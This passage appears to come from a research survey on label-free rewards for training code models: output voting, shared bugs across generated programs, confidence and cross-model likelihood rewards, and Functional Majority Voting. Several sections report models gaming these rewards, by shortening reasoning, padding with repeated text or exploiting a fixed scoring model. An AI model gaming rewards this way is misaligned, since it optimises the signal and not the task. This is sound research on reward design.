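Running more probes helps up to a point. Xu and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the score separates correct programs from incorrect ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, the AUC was 0.706 with one generated probe, 0.774 with five, 0.790 with ten and 0.799 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty added only 0.009, so most of the remaining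 errors are not caused by having too few probes of this kind.

Better inputs may improve the vote more than extra inputs would. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) studied a similar vote, used to pick one program out of many, and found that inputs from a purpose-built verifier led to much better choices than random inputs. On problems from USACO, an American programming contest for school students, the verifier's inputs also led to better choices than the inputs from the benchmark's own tests.

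The model's probes also leave out very large inputs. Xu and colleagues limit each input to 5,000 characters and ask the model for moderate sizes when a problem allows very large ones. A list of 200,000 numbers doesn't fit within that limit, so a program too slow for such a list can score as well as a fast one.

### Errors that programs share

Well-chosen inputs don't help if most of the programs make the same mistake on them. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models could write code. In N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical systems, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

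Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and then all 27 ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

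About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, since they found nothing unclear in the relevant parts of the specification.

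Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made errors in the same two conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, with the longest side as its diameter. This mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs.

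Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419, because voting removes an error unless at least two of the three programs share it. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all eighteen had the circle mistake, 31% of the groups would contain at least two of them, which is close to the 32% of groups that failed at least once.

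### Samples from the same model

In label-free training, all the samples come from one model, so they are likely to differ less than programs from different students or agents. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. For each remaining pair of faulty programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and the other fails 5, one shared failure is expected by chance.

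On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the share rose to 71.8%. Some of this overlap would occur even if the programs shared no mistakes, because more programs fail the harder tests. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but tests also vary in difficulty within each group.

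They also calculated that a majority vote among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models. Using five programs instead of three did not help in either case. Prompting for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed.

When Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs, they found the same few faults behind many different failures. On one problem, many programs looped through K steps instead of using a direct formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used only overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, when the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Programs can therefore produce different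 outputs and still be based on the same misunderstanding.

Programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs. Under the consensus score, a correct minority can then win because the wrong votes are split, as in the array-counting example. Nogueira and colleagues count a vote as failed unless more than half of the programs pass the test, so their figures may overstate how much shared failures harm a vote for the most common output. This hardly matters in the missile task, because each condition is either true or false, and two programs that get it wrong give the same value.

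Studies of multiple-choice questions have measured how often models give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identified two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong answers, though, so wrong models agree by chance much more often than wrong programs would.

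Studies differ on whether better models share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but that programs sampled from the same strong model still failed on the same tests. Only the similarity within one model matters for label-free training.

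Models probably learn some of their shared bugs from the code they are trained on. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including versions of GPT-4, on completing code at points where human programmers had introduced bugs. The models were wrong about as often as they were right, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. These models are now old, and the test deliberately used error-prone code, so the 44% figure is not an estimate for ordinary programming. The result does suggest that many samples might contain the same bug because that bug is already common in human code.

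### What a shared bug does to the rewards

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of one or more numbers in a list. A common mistake is to set the initial best total to zero. The program then works on most lists, but for −3, −1, −2 it prints 0 instead of −1.

If 12 of 16 programs contain this bug and the other four are correct, then in a vote on that one list the winning wrong output has a share of m = 0.75 and the correct output has c = 0.25. Reward accuracy is 1 − m − c = 0, because the 12 wrong programs get a reward of 1 and the four correct ones get 0. If the 12 wrong programs had each given a different output, the correct programs would have won with four votes and every reward would have been right.

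Averaging the consensus score over several inputs doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of the error. Suppose only one of ten inputs is a list of negative numbers, so the buggy programs score 1.0 and the correct ones 0.9. GRPO then gives the buggy programs an advantage of +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73. They would get the same advantages if they disagreed on all ten inputs, because when a group has only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

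If none of the probes is a list of negative numbers, all 16 programs score 1.0 and the group gives no update. Adding such a list exposes the bug but makes training worse, because most of the programs have the bug and the majority vote rewards their wrong output. A better set of probes helps only when the correct output can win the vote.

Lucky hits, where a wrong output correctly earns no credit because it differs from the wrong winning output, can't occur on tasks with yes-or-no outputs. If the wrong output wins on a probe, every program that runs successfully gave either that output or the correct one, so m + c = 1 among those programs and each gets the wrong credit for that probe. Wrong programs have more ways to differ when outputs are large numbers or long lists, as wrong solutions do on AIME problems in mathematics.

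A mistake such as starting a total at zero can also recur on many different problems. According to the batch-level account, such errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

### Tasks with several correct outputs

So far, correct programs have always agreed with each other. For some tasks they need not. Suppose a program must put three jobs in order (washing, drying and sweeping), and the only rule is that washing comes before drying. Three orders are correct:

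- wash, dry, sweep
- wash, sweep, dry
- sweep, wash, dry

Majority voting can reward the wrong programs when a task has several correct answers. Suppose nine programs must each print an order for three chores, with washing before drying. Six programs are correct, and two of them print each of the three valid orders: "wash, dry, sweep", "wash, sweep, dry" and "sweep, wash, dry". The other three have the rule backwards and all print "dry, wash, sweep". That order wins with three votes, so the three wrong programs are rewarded and the six correct ones are not. The share of programs that are correct, c, is 0.67, while the winning answer's share of the votes, m, is 0.33. If the task had only one correct answer, all the correct programs would print it, so c could not be larger than m when a wrong answer won.

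Computer scientists call this task topological sorting. *CodeContests+* (2025) points out that n items can have up to n! valid orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten items with no ordering rules. Comparing outputs exactly can also reject correct programs for less obvious reasons. *ScaleBox* (2026) lists problems with several equally good paths and small differences in decimal precision among them.

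Such tasks are common in programming contests. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark based on the Codeforces site, examined 100 randomly chosen problems and found that 30 needed a special judge, a program that checks whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with one reference output. In the jobs example, the judge would read the rule and the printed order, and check that washing comes before drying. A reliable special judge removes the need for a vote because it can reward each program directly.

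Since LiveCodeBench leaves these problems out, results on it probably overstate how well the consensus score would work on contest problems in general.

### How well the score predicts hidden-test results

Xu and colleagues compared the score with hidden-test results on LiveCodeBench. The AUC was 0.790 for Qwen3-4B and 0.750 for Qwen3-8B, so agreement does carry information about correctness. But if these figures pool programs from different problems, they partly reflect the score's ability to separate easy problems from hard ones, since programs agree more on easy problems. That ability would not help in training, because GRPO compares only programs written for the same problem.

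Xu and colleagues report how many programs failed the hidden tests at different scores. They conclude that a low score is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but a high score does not guarantee that it is right. But before training, about 74% of each model's programs failed overall, so the failure rate at each score is most useful when compared with that figure.

Odds make this comparison easier. For Qwen3-4B, the odds of failure are 74 to 26, or about 2.8 to 1, before the score is known. Among programs that score at most 0.5, 92% fail, so the odds are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. A low score therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 4. The table gives the same calculation for the other scores, using the odds of success for high scores.

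| Consensus score | Qwen3-4B: share that fail | Change in odds | Qwen3-8B: share that fail | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 74.0% | None | 74.4% | None |
| At most 0.25 | 91.1% | Failure × 3.6 | 91.0% | Failure × 3.5 |
| At most 0.5 | 92.0% | Failure × 4.0 | 91.3% | Failure × 3.6 |
| At least 0.9 | 50.7% | Success × 2.8 | 54.6% | Success × 2.4 |
| Exactly 1.0 | 44.2% | Success × 3.6 | 51.9% | Success × 2.7 |

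Low scores are slightly stronger evidence of failure than perfect scores are of success. For Qwen3-4B, a score of at most 0.5 multiplies the odds of failure by 4.0, and a perfect score multiplies the odds of success by 3.6. For Qwen3-8B, the difference is larger, with factors of 3.6 and 2.7. Extremely low scores are no more informative than moderately low ones.

The verdicts differ much more in certainty. A program with a low score is about 92% likely to be wrong, whereas a program with a perfect score is only 48% to 56% likely to be right. Most of this difference arises because a randomly chosen program is already 74% likely to be wrong. If a model were right on 74% of its attempts and the scores changed the odds by the same factors as for Qwen3-4B, a perfect score would make a program 91% likely to be right, and a low score would make it only 59% likely to be wrong. The factors might well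 change with a different model, but the calculation shows how much the certainty of a verdict depends on the model's accuracy.

Certainty still matters for training because it determines how often an update pushes the model in the wrong direction. About half of the programs with perfect scores are wrong, whereas only 8% to 9% of those scoring 0.5 or less are correct. Xu and colleagues therefore train mainly by penalising low scores. Some low scores have little to do with disagreement, since a program that crashes on every input scores zero whatever the others do. The published figures don't separate crashes from wrong outputs, so it's unclear how much of the evidence comes from the vote itself.

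Voting on outputs can be much more accurate with a stronger model. *X-Coder* (2026) used DeepSeek's R1-0528, which is far larger than the two Qwen models, to write eight programs for each of 500 problems with verified tests. The most common output was wrong on 5.27% of the test inputs. However, a program normally has to pass every test, so one wrong output is enough to make a test suite reject every correct program. If the errors were spread evenly, about two-thirds of 20-test suites built from these votes would contain at least one wrong output. The errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, which would leave more suites without errors.

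## Rewards that do not run the program

Comparing programs by their outputs requires a sandbox and a set of inputs. Other rewards need neither, because they use only the text of a response or the probabilities a language model assigns to its tokens. Researchers developed these rewards mainly for mathematics and prose.

### Four measures of confidence

A model is confident about the next token when it gives nearly all of the probability to one token in its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can produce. A confidence reward computes a number from the probabilities at each step and averages it over the whole response, without using the correct answer.

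Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four of these rewards on programming problems. In the formulas below, p is the model's distribution at one step, V is the vocabulary size, and y is the token drawn. The last two columns give the values at a confident step and an unsure step, using an invented vocabulary of four tokens. The probabilities are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 at the confident step, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at the unsure step. The model draws the most likely token both times.

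| Reward | Value at one step | Confident step | Unsure step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Token entropy | Σ p(v) log p(v) | −0.59 | −1.28 |
| Trajectory entropy | log p(y) | −0.16 | −0.92 |
| Probability disparity | p(most likely) − p(second most likely) | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread. The paper prints this expanded formula with its signs reversed, which would reward uncertainty. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the token-entropy reward is its negative. Trajectory entropy depends only on the token drawn, so one of the 5% tokens at the confident step would have scored −3.00. Its average over a response is the logarithm of the response's probability, divided by the response's length. Probability disparity is the probability of the most likely token minus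 that of the second most likely. The version described by He and colleagues covers only the final answer, whereas Jin and colleagues applied it to every token, including those in the reasoning.

### Early gains and later losses on code

Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already tuned on long reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. For each problem, they drew 16 samples of up to 8,192 tokens, and they ran GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the original model. For comparison, they also did a run with rewards from trusted tests. They measured single-sample accuracy on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, whose 279 problems date from August 2024 to February 2025.

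Test-based training reached 15.4% at step 100. The confidence rewards got to about the same level sooner and then lost ground:

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (around step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (around step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% (around step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (around step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

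Token entropy's best result is 1.2 points above the test-based figure, or about three problems out of 279. Stopping training at the right moment would also require trusted tests to measure accuracy.

By step 80 the test-based run was ahead. With up to 16,000 tokens per response, it solved 17.9% of the problems with one sample and 30.8% with eight. The run trained on trajectory entropy, the best of the confidence rewards, solved 14.7% and 26.9%. Confidence training was behind on both measures, so it had not simply exchanged rare solutions for more reliable ones.

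### Why the responses shrank

With all four confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With test-based rewards, it stayed at about 5,300. All four confidence formulas divide by response length, so short responses score well because of the content they omit rather than their length itself.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three of the same rewards on mathematics and found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training. These words often appear where the reasoning could go several ways and the model's probabilities are spread out. Code is usually more predictable once the model has settled on an approach, because much of it is fixed syntax.

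Suppose a response has 900 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −1.0, followed by a 100-token program with an average of −0.1. Its trajectory-entropy reward is the average over all 1,000 tokens, −0.91. Cutting the reasoning to 100 tokens raises the reward to −0.55, and removing the reasoning entirely raises it to −0.10, whether or not the program works. GRPO reinforces the samples with the least reasoning, so the next group contains less reasoning.

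Padding can also raise an average. If the model writes the same program and then repeats a phrase for 900 tokens whose log-probabilities average −0.01, the reward rises to −0.02. He et al. saw entropy rewards produce this kind of repetition in mathematics. A reward that multiplies the token probabilities instead of averaging them led to very short answers, since each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1.

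Jin and colleagues' longer runs ended with either short or long responses, depending on the reward. With self-certainty, responses kept shrinking, to about 600 tokens. With the other three rewards, they had grown to at least 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, by steps 150 to 170, and the model's entropy was almost zero. With eight or twelve samples per problem instead of sixteen, those three rewards also produced short responses.

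The early gains may have little to do with better programming. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues traced most of the early improvement to following instructions more closely, and models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. On code, the original responses averaged 7,300 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so many of them probably reached the limit before completing the program. Slightly shorter reasoning would let more of them finish, even if the programs were no better.

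Changing the settings altered the speed and form of the collapse but did not prevent it. With a small drift penalty, training on trajectory entropy ended at 14.2% and training on probability disparity at 14.1%, both slightly above their results without the penalty. Three passes over each batch of samples instead of one lowered the result for token entropy to 8.3%. Test-based training with three passes and looser limits on each update reached 17.7%, so extra updates can help when the reward measures correctness.

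### Larger models and a random reward

Jin and colleagues also trained two larger models and repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter runs with a limit of 16,000 tokens. For two of the three models, they added a control with random rewards. The table gives accuracy on the same version of LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability disparity) | 15.2% |
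| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | No run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability disparity) | 15.5% |

(The random-reward figure for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from an evaluation with longer responses, on which test-based training scored 21.4%.)

For the smallest model, random rewards did slightly better than the best confidence reward. Qwen3-4B is an exception to the general pattern, since self-certainty beat test-based training by 6.9 points and kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On the next version of the benchmark, with problems from February to May 2025, the two were nearly level at 26.3% and 26.5%.

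Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards become useful once a model is capable enough. Size alone can't be the reason, because the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed much as the smallest one did. Without a random-reward run on Qwen3-4B, we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding confidence. A longer run might have ended differently, since the smallest model's self-certainty score was lowest at step 200.

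### Confidence as a sign of correctness

A confidence reward can teach a model to program only if correct programs tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. To check this, Jin and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from models at step 105. All four confidence measures separated correct from incorrect programs less well after confidence training than after test-based training, because confidence training had raised the scores of both groups and made them overlap more. The reward therefore becomes less informative as training goes on. Part of the remaining separation may only reflect differences in difficulty between problems, as with the consensus score.

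Since the early steps do no harm, confidence training might serve as a first stage that reduces the need for tests. Jin and colleagues gave models from several points in the self-certainty run 40 steps of test-based training each. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from test-based training alone. The model from step 80 reached 12.5%, and the one from step 105 reached 12.0%. They conclude that the first stage brings no significant improvement.

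The damage from some of the other rewards was easier to undo. The model that switched to test-based training after 105 steps of token entropy recovered to 14.8%, compared with 15.1% for a switch at step 50. The trajectory-entropy model that switched late reached 13.9%, then fell to 12.9%.

Training on the benchmark's 279 problems, without their tests, delayed the collapse. Response length fell at around step 70, and accuracy dropped from 16% to 10% with the self-certainty reward but stayed at about 14% with the token-entropy reward. Majority-vote training in mathematics was also more stable on small training sets.

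### Universal self-consistency

Prose can't be run to produce outputs for comparison, and two good summaries of a report will rarely match word for word. One solution is to have a model decide which response agrees best with the others. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses, put them all into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. They used the method to choose an answer, not to train a model.

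On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 67.7% of answers from Google's PaLM 2-L were truthful with this method, compared with 62.1% with greedy decoding. The method also worked on code without running it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 45.5% on a benchmark of database queries, compared with 45.6% for a vote on the queries' results and 42.4% for greedy decoding. On Python for data analysis, it scored 30.1%, compared with 30.3% for the best vote on outputs. The programs were short, and both methods first discarded any with invalid syntax.

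The model counted votes imperfectly. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from eight to sixteen, although more responses should make a vote more reliable. A prompt with sixteen full programs would be even longer than one with sixteen math responses.

If most responses contain the same error, instructing the model to find the most consistent one leads it to that error. Reading the other responses may not help the model notice it. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of small models that discuss factual claims with each other, found that groups of some models confidently agreed on false claims.

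Rewarding only the selected response would create another difficulty, because GRPO would make the other seven less likely, even those that mean the same thing in different words. A usable reward would have to score every response for its agreement with the rest.

Newer measurements suggest that the gain depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, had Llama-3.1-8B choose among five answers on seven reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. Universal self-consistency raised the average score for Llama's own answers from 43.4% with a random choice to 48.4%, but for GPT-4o's answers only from 68.4% to 69.4%. Choosing by self-certainty did slightly better, at 50.0% and 69.6%. Confidence can thus help to select a finished answer even though it makes a poor training target, because selection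 doesn't teach the model to produce confident text.

### Semantic voting

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, score every response by its similarity to the others. A small embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score of response j among N responses is

Sⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ cos(eⱼ, eₖ), for all k ≠ j

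Here eⱼ is the vector for response j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Before scoring, a clustering algorithm groups similar responses and discards all but the largest group. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses in that group form a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such pairs to make the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

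Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on translation into English and on summarisation, with 64 samples per input and six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly every score improved. On translation from German, the smallest Qwen model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.1 to 18.0. Rewarding low entropy did about as well for that model, at 18.2, but it reduced Llama-8B's score from 20.2 to zero, whereas semantic voting raised it to 20.8. When they reversed the training pairs, most models ended up worse than they had started, so the gains did not come from training on just any signal.

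Semantic voting was less dependable as a GRPO reward, and its results varied noticeably between runs. A reward based on the size of each response's cluster was more stable. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to semantic voting's fine-grained scores, which rank every response above or below every other even when the differences are mostly noise.

A fluent mistake shared by most responses would win this vote too. Suppose four translations share a mistake and two are correct, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.6 between the groups. Each wrong translation scores (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.65, and each correct one scores 0.55. Clustering would remove the correct translations before scoring, and DPO would then train the model to prefer a typical version of the mistake over a less typical one.

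Jiang and colleagues did not test programs, which would be a harder case. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can break a program while barely changing its text, and two correct programs that use different algorithms may look very different. Voting on outputs avoids both problems.

### Likelihood under a second model

The methods described so far depend on a model's own samples or probabilities, so a mistake the model makes confidently and often can earn a high reward. A second model may not make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus across models chose better answers than a vote among one model's samples, although errors the models share limit its accuracy.

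Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model without having it write anything. It reads each response and computes how likely it would have been to produce the same tokens. In the simplest version, the reward is

r = (1/T) Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the response, and q gives the second model's probabilities. This is the trajectory-entropy reward with another model's probabilities in place of the generator's own. In their main experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi give each token a separate reward and compare it with the tokens at the same position in the other samples.

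The researchers trained small models on 5,000 everyday instructions; the second model was Google's Gemma. Two larger language models then judged the results on 805 other prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons with their earlier versions, where 50% would mean no change. One of them won 44.0% of its comparisons with a version trained on preference labels, which the paper describes as a match.

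A control run puts the smaller gains in doubt. When the second model had random weights, and so no knowledge of language, Qwen2.5-0.5B still won 55.8% of its comparisons. A capable second model raised this to about 70%, so most of the gain for that generator came from the second model's knowledge. But three of the six main results, at 52.5%, 53.3% and 55.0%, are below the random control. Those results are for other generators, and the paper doesn't report a random control for them.

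The reward favours plausible text, whether or not it is true. Before training, one model answered only "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. After training, it falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. Another trained model solved 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2) in neat numbered steps but got x = 0 instead of x = 10.

### How well a second model spots errors

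*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how well a second model's surprise separates right answers from wrong ones, without any training. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the AUC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. On GSM8K, where the response includes written-out reasoning, the main results range from 0.65 to 0.70. A second model that could solve 90% of the problems itself gave an AUC no higher than 0.66.

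A small error has little effect on the average log-probability of a long response. Suppose a program has 300 tokens and one wrong token breaks it. If the second model gives that token a probability of 0.01, where the right one would have had 0.90, the average falls by only 4.5/300, or 0.015. A more conventional style that lifts the average from −0.30 to −0.25 changes it by more than three times as much. Separate rewards for each token avoid the averaging, but comparing them across programs by position makes little sense for code, because the fiftieth token may be a variable name in one program and a bracket in another.

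The second model may assign a high probability to a common bug. For instance, if it was trained on human code, it would probably assign a high probability to starting the best total at zero in a program for the largest-sum task. If most samples contain the bug, they would all score well. But unlike a vote, the reward does not increase with the number of samples that agree, so a correct minority could still win if the second model assigned its text a higher probability.

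### Gaming the second model

Gorbett and Shirazi state that the signal "cannot be gamed through self-consistency", because the second model is independent of the generator. They are right in the narrow sense that a generator earns nothing extra for repeating the same answer in every sample. But the second model's weights never change, so the generator can learn what kind of text the second model predicts easily. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge in their limitations section that the generator could drift towards the second model's style or its most likely outputs.

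The mathematics points the same way. If π is the generator's distribution over whole responses, H its entropy, and KL a measure of how far π is from q, the expected total log-likelihood is

E[log q(y | x)] = −H(π) − KL(π ‖ q)

The second term pulls the generator towards the second model, but the first rewards it for less varied responses. The best strategy is therefore to give the second model's single most likely response every time, rather than imitate its range of responses. Gorbett and Shirazi suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original model limits this drift, but they set the penalty to zero in their experiments. They saw no collapse in one pass over 5,000 instructions and did not test longer training.

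On-policy distillation, a closely related method, provides evidence that a model can exploit another's probabilities. A student model writes responses, and a teacher model scores each token. The token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training students this way on mathematics raised the share of responses with repetitive loops from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

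Each repetition makes the next one more predictable, so the teacher did not correct the loops. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between the two models by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued such text itself, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

Cross-model entropy could make this worse. In distillation, when the text repeats in a loop, the student and teacher both give the next token a probability close to 1, so the advantage is close to zero and the loop gets little correction. Cross-model entropy doesn't subtract the student's log-probability, so the loop gets close to the highest possible reward, which is a log-probability of zero. A second model from a different family might share fewer factual errors with the generator, but it would probably predict repeated text just as easily.

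Yu and colleagues got better results by training only on the token positions where the two models disagreed most. Ordinary distillation gave the student an accuracy of 6.9%. Training on only the 60% of positions with the closest agreement gave 7.2%, while training on only the 20% with the greatest disagreement gave 14.6%.

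## Voting on what programs output

The alternative to judging text or confidence is to run the programs and vote on their outputs. Researchers used such votes for several years to choose among finished programs before using the votes as a training reward.

### Clusters and agreement scores

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that generated up to a million programs for each contest problem but submitted at most ten. AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, many of them equivalent, so a separate model wrote new inputs for the problem. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. The paper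 suggests that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways.

With a million samples per problem, clustering raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%. On the test set, with 100,000 samples, it raised the share from 27.7% to 29.6%. Picking the correct cluster was easy here because the example tests had already removed most of the wrong programs and, with ten submissions, the correct cluster didn't have to be the largest.

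*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between sampled programs to pick one of them. Its method, MBR-Exec, is named after minimum Bayes risk, the principle of choosing the candidate with the smallest expected loss. The loss between two programs is 0 if their outputs match on every input and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes counts as different from all the others, even those that also crash. MBR-Exec adds up each program's losses against the other samples and picks the one with the lowest total. Since only exact matches count, the chosen program always comes from the largest group with matching outputs.

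On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, MBR-Exec scored 63.6% with 25 samples from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding. Much of that gain may come from avoiding queries that crash, since the results were even better when Shi and colleagues simply took the most probable query among those that ran.

A softer loss, the share of inputs on which two programs differ, made no significant difference on a set of basic Python problems with three inputs each. Using more than one input clearly helped, but three were no better than two.

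### Functional Majority Voting

Launer and colleagues adopted the softer kind of agreement and called the method Functional Majority Voting (FMV). For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Sample N programs from the model.
2. Run every program on the same K inputs and record the outputs.
3. Drop any program that crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid output on any input.
4. Score each remaining program by counting how often its outputs match those of the others.
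5. Pick the program with the highest score.

The score of program i is

S(cᵢ) = Σⱼ Σₖ 1[oᵢₖ = oⱼₖ], for all j ≠ i

where oᵢₖ is the output of program i on input k, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Semantic voting, the embedding method from the previous section, has a score of the same form, with the similarity of two texts in place of matching outputs. FMV needs no embedding model and no predicted outputs, which an earlier method called CodeT also asks the model to write.

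Launer and colleagues argue that exact matching is brittle because it treats two programs that differ on a single edge case as having nothing in common. Suppose ten programs run on ten inputs. Three are correct, and four share a bug that gives the same wrong output on two of the inputs. The other three each fail on a different input, and none of those inputs exposes the bug. Exact matching picks a program with the shared bug, by four votes to three. Under FMV, a correct program scores 79 and one with the shared bug scores 75. The correct programs score higher because the three nearly correct programs give the right output on both inputs that expose the bug. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) also gives a theoretical case for combining programs that behave similarly.

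*Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues, provides some evidence for soft agreement. They sampled 200 programs from GPT-3.5 Turbo for each problem in HumanEval, the set of Python problems from the Codex paper, and used inputs written by the model. Accuracy was 68.4% without selection, 73.0% with MBR-Exec and 79.9% with a soft agreement score much like FMV's. The soft version also cleaned the programs and inputs, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the scoring rule.

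They also measured how thoroughly model-written tests exercise a program. On average, the tests ran about 86% of the lines but only about 62% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program can take depending on its data. A vote can't detect bugs in the many branches that the tests don't run.

### A target built one input at a time

Selection has to end with a program, but training only needs a list of outputs to compare samples with. Launer and colleagues tried two such lists as targets. The first is the outputs of the program that FMV picks. The second, pointwise FMV, takes the most common output for each input, so the full list may not match the outputs of any sampled program.

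For example, suppose the task is to print the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. Four programs each have one bug:

- Program A prints −1 for an empty list.
- Program B starts its search for the largest number at zero, so it fails when every number is negative.
- Program C prints the difference between the first and last numbers.
- Program D prints "none" for an empty list.

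| Program | Empty list | −2, −7 | 4, 9, 3 | FMV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| D | none | 5 | 6 | 4 |
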